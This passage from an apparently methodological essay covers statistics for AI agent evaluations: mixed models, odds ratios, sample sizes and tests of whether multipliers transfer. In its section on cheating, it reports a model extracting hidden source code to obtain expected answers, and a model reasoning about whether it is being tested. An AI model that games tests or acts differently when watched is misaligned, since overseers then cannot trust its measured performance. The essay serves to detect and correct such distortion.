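Each x is 0 at the reference level and 1 at the adverse level, so the odds ratio for the first factor is e raised to the power b₁. Each case has its own u, which is higher for harder cases. The term u is a "random effect", meaning that the model treats its values as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. To include an interaction between the first two factors, the engineer adds the term b₁₂x₁x₂.

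Researchers now use such models on AI test results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt a random effect and reports odds ratios for the conditions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that Miller's methods for paired and grouped questions are special cases of one such model. It also warns that the results depend on choosing the right random effects, and illustrates this with its own first attempt.

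A common mistake is to let difficulty vary between cases but assume that a condition affects them all equally. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), on software that grades short answers, found that such simple models can give overly optimistic or unstable conclusions. Tool faults matter mostly for cases that need the tool, so the engineer should add a second random effect that lets the influence of these faults vary by case.

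The odds ratio from a mixed model applies to individual cases. As with task length, combining easy and hard cases hides part of the effect. Suppose half the cases fail 2% of the time and half fail 50% of the time, and a condition triples the odds of failure on every case. The two rates rise to 5.8% and 75%, so the overall rate rises from 26% to 40%, an odds ratio of only 1.9. Tripling the odds for the overall rate would instead predict 51%, so the ratio should be applied to each kind of case before averaging.

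The average should also weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in use. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. Their overall estimate is about 66%, midway between the two. Pooling all the answers would give 78%, because the reasoning tests had over five times as many questions. Neither overall figure is a component's success rate unless its real work has the same mix of coding and reasoning.

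HiBayES also illustrates how a condition's effect can depend on the model and the task. On GAIA, more reasoning effort improved OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it improved o1 only on easy and medium tasks. However, the framework's rule for deciding that two models are equivalent seems unsafe. It treats them as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. With few runs, an interval can be very wide, so this rule could lead an engineer to conclude that a condition has no effect when the experiment was too small to detect one.

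### How many runs a multiplier needs

Suppose the agent fails 10 of 1,000 runs with sound tools and 30 of 1,000 with faulty ones, and each run uses a different case. The multiplier is 3. The standard error of its logarithm is

√(1/10 − 1/1,000 + 1/30 − 1/1,000) = 0.36

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true multiplier could be from about 1.5 to 6.1. Ten times as many runs, with the same failure rates, would narrow the interval to between 2.4 and 3.8. The number of failures matters more than the number of runs, because the terms 1/10 and 1/30 make up almost all of the error.

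If each set of 1,000 runs came instead from 100 cases with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.8, and the two sets used different cases, the interval would extend from 0.4 to 23. The engineer couldn't tell whether faults make failure more likely. Using the same cases in both conditions would recover some of the precision.

Very reliable components may not fail at all in the baseline runs, which leaves the multiplier without an upper limit. No failures in 3,000 independent runs suggests a baseline failure rate below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If faulty tools then cause 30 failures in 3,000 runs, a rate of 1%, the multiplier is probably at least about 10, but it could be 1,000 because the baseline rate could be far below 0.1%.

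The engineer shouldn't calculate multipliers from only a few cases. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Interactions on three scales

Suppose the agent fails 2% of the time in the reference condition, 6% with long logs and 10% with faulty tools. The predicted rate for both together depends on the rule:

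| Rule | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Add the increases | 2% + 4% + 8% | 14% |
| Multiply the rates | 2% × 3 × 5 | 30% |
| Multiply the odds | 2/98 × 3.13 × 5.44 = 0.35 | 26% |

Suppose the measured rate is 20%, above the first prediction and below the other two. Because the mixed logistic model works on the odds scale, its extra term would then be negative, and a reader could wrongly conclude that long logs protect against faulty tools.

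The predictions are uncertain too. If each rate comes from 1,000 independent runs, the additive prediction could range from about 11% to 17%, and the multiplicative one from 18% to 51%. A measured 20% would count strongly against addition but would be compatible with either kind of multiplication. If the odds rule were true, telling those two kinds apart would take about 26,000 runs per condition.

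For most decisions about this agent, the difference between 26% and 30% hardly matters. A full factorial experiment also measures the joint rate directly, so the engineer needs a rule only for untested combinations. When the predicted rates are high, the odds rule is safer because its result can't exceed 100%.

### Cheating and recognised tests

The treatment of cheating can change a result more than any of these statistical choices. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

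| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral compromise.

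METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. In a factorial experiment, a change of wording could appear to reduce failures only because it led to more cheating. The work-order agent could cheat because the historical database may contain the order that a technician filed for the same breakdown, and the agent could copy the right code from it without reading the log. Before each run, the engineer should delete all records dated after the breakdown. The engineer should also read a sample of the successful runs for other shortcuts and, if any turn up, report the multipliers under each way of scoring them.

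A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. Such a change in behaviour would distort a multiplier if the model recognised tests more often in one condition than in the other. Suppose that in real use an agent fails 2% of the time with sound tools and 10% with faulty ones, which gives a multiplier of 5. Suppose also that it fails half as often when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs with sound tools but in 80% of runs with faulty ones, because the faults look artificial, the measured rates will be 1.8% and 6%, and the multiplier will be 3.3. If suspicion were equally common in both conditions, the multiplier would still be 5, although both rates would be too low.

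Replaying real faults from the service's own logs should make it harder for the agent to recognise the test. The engineer can also check 500 orders the agent has filed in ordinary use under the reference condition. This sample would estimate a failure rate near 2% to within about 1.2 percentage points, so the check would reveal an agent that failed 2% of the time in tests but 6% in use.

### When the model changes

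Each published multiplier should list the exact model version, prompt, tools and scaffold, and expire when any of them changes. A fixed expiry date is less useful because a developer could update the model the day after publication.

Checking the nominal rate is fairly easy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the engineer needs about 1,140 independent runs of each version, or fewer if both versions run the same cases. Checking a multiplier is harder. If the old estimate has an interval from 1.5 to 6.1, the multiplier could double without the engineer detecting it. A practical compromise would be to rerun the reference condition, each adverse level alone and the worst few combinations after every update, and repeat the full experiment if any rate falls outside the range predicted from the old results.

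### Testing whether multipliers transfer

If multipliers held across models and jobs, engineers wouldn't have to repeat the whole experiment for each new component. A held-out test could show whether they do, by estimating the multipliers from some of the data and checking them against the rest. It might test ten models from at least three developers on three jobs, such as filing work orders, summarising a machine's condition and recommending maintenance from alerts.

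1. Estimate the odds ratios from eight of the models on two of the jobs.
2. Freeze the estimates, and publish them with their prediction intervals and a pass mark.
3. Measure only the reference failure rate for the other two models on all three jobs, and for the first eight models on the third job.
4. Use the frozen odds ratios to predict the failure rates in the other 31 combinations.
5. Run those combinations and compare.

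The experiments should report results separately for new models, new jobs and both at once, because multipliers might transfer to new models but not new jobs, or the reverse. The held-out models should also differ in their reference failure rates. At a reference rate of 4%, an odds ratio of 3 predicts a failure rate of 11% and an error ratio of 3 predicts 12%, which are hard to tell apart, but at 20% they predict 43% and 60%.

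About 29 of every 31 measured rates should fall inside their 95% prediction intervals. Very wide intervals could meet this criterion too, so the predictions should also be closer to the measured rates than predictions that assume every multiplier is 1. They should also do at least as well as odds ratios from a small experiment on the new component, say with 50 cases, because otherwise the engineer might as well run that experiment.

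*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) carried out part of such a test on AI models that grade batches of answers. The researchers froze a fitted mixed model for each judge, collected 100 new batches and found that 34 of 36 measured probabilities fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. This is a good result, but the same judges graded the new batches, so it doesn't show that estimates from one model can predict another.

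There is less evidence that multipliers transfer between models. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), which crossed six factors in 144 runs, the effect of reasoning effort could be interpreted only within a single agent. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) dropped a planned agent from another developer from one of its experiments, under a rule set in advance, because the failure under study occurred in none of 120 pilot runs. The paper acknowledges that this left the question of other models open. A transfer test should include models that seldom fail, because excluding them would make the multipliers look more general than they are.

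The number of models matters more than the number of runs. Suppose three models have odds ratios for faulty tools of 2.5, 3 and 5, each measured perfectly. If the logarithms of such ratios follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth model is about 0.6 to 20. With eight models that had the same average and spread, it would be about 1.4 to 8.2.
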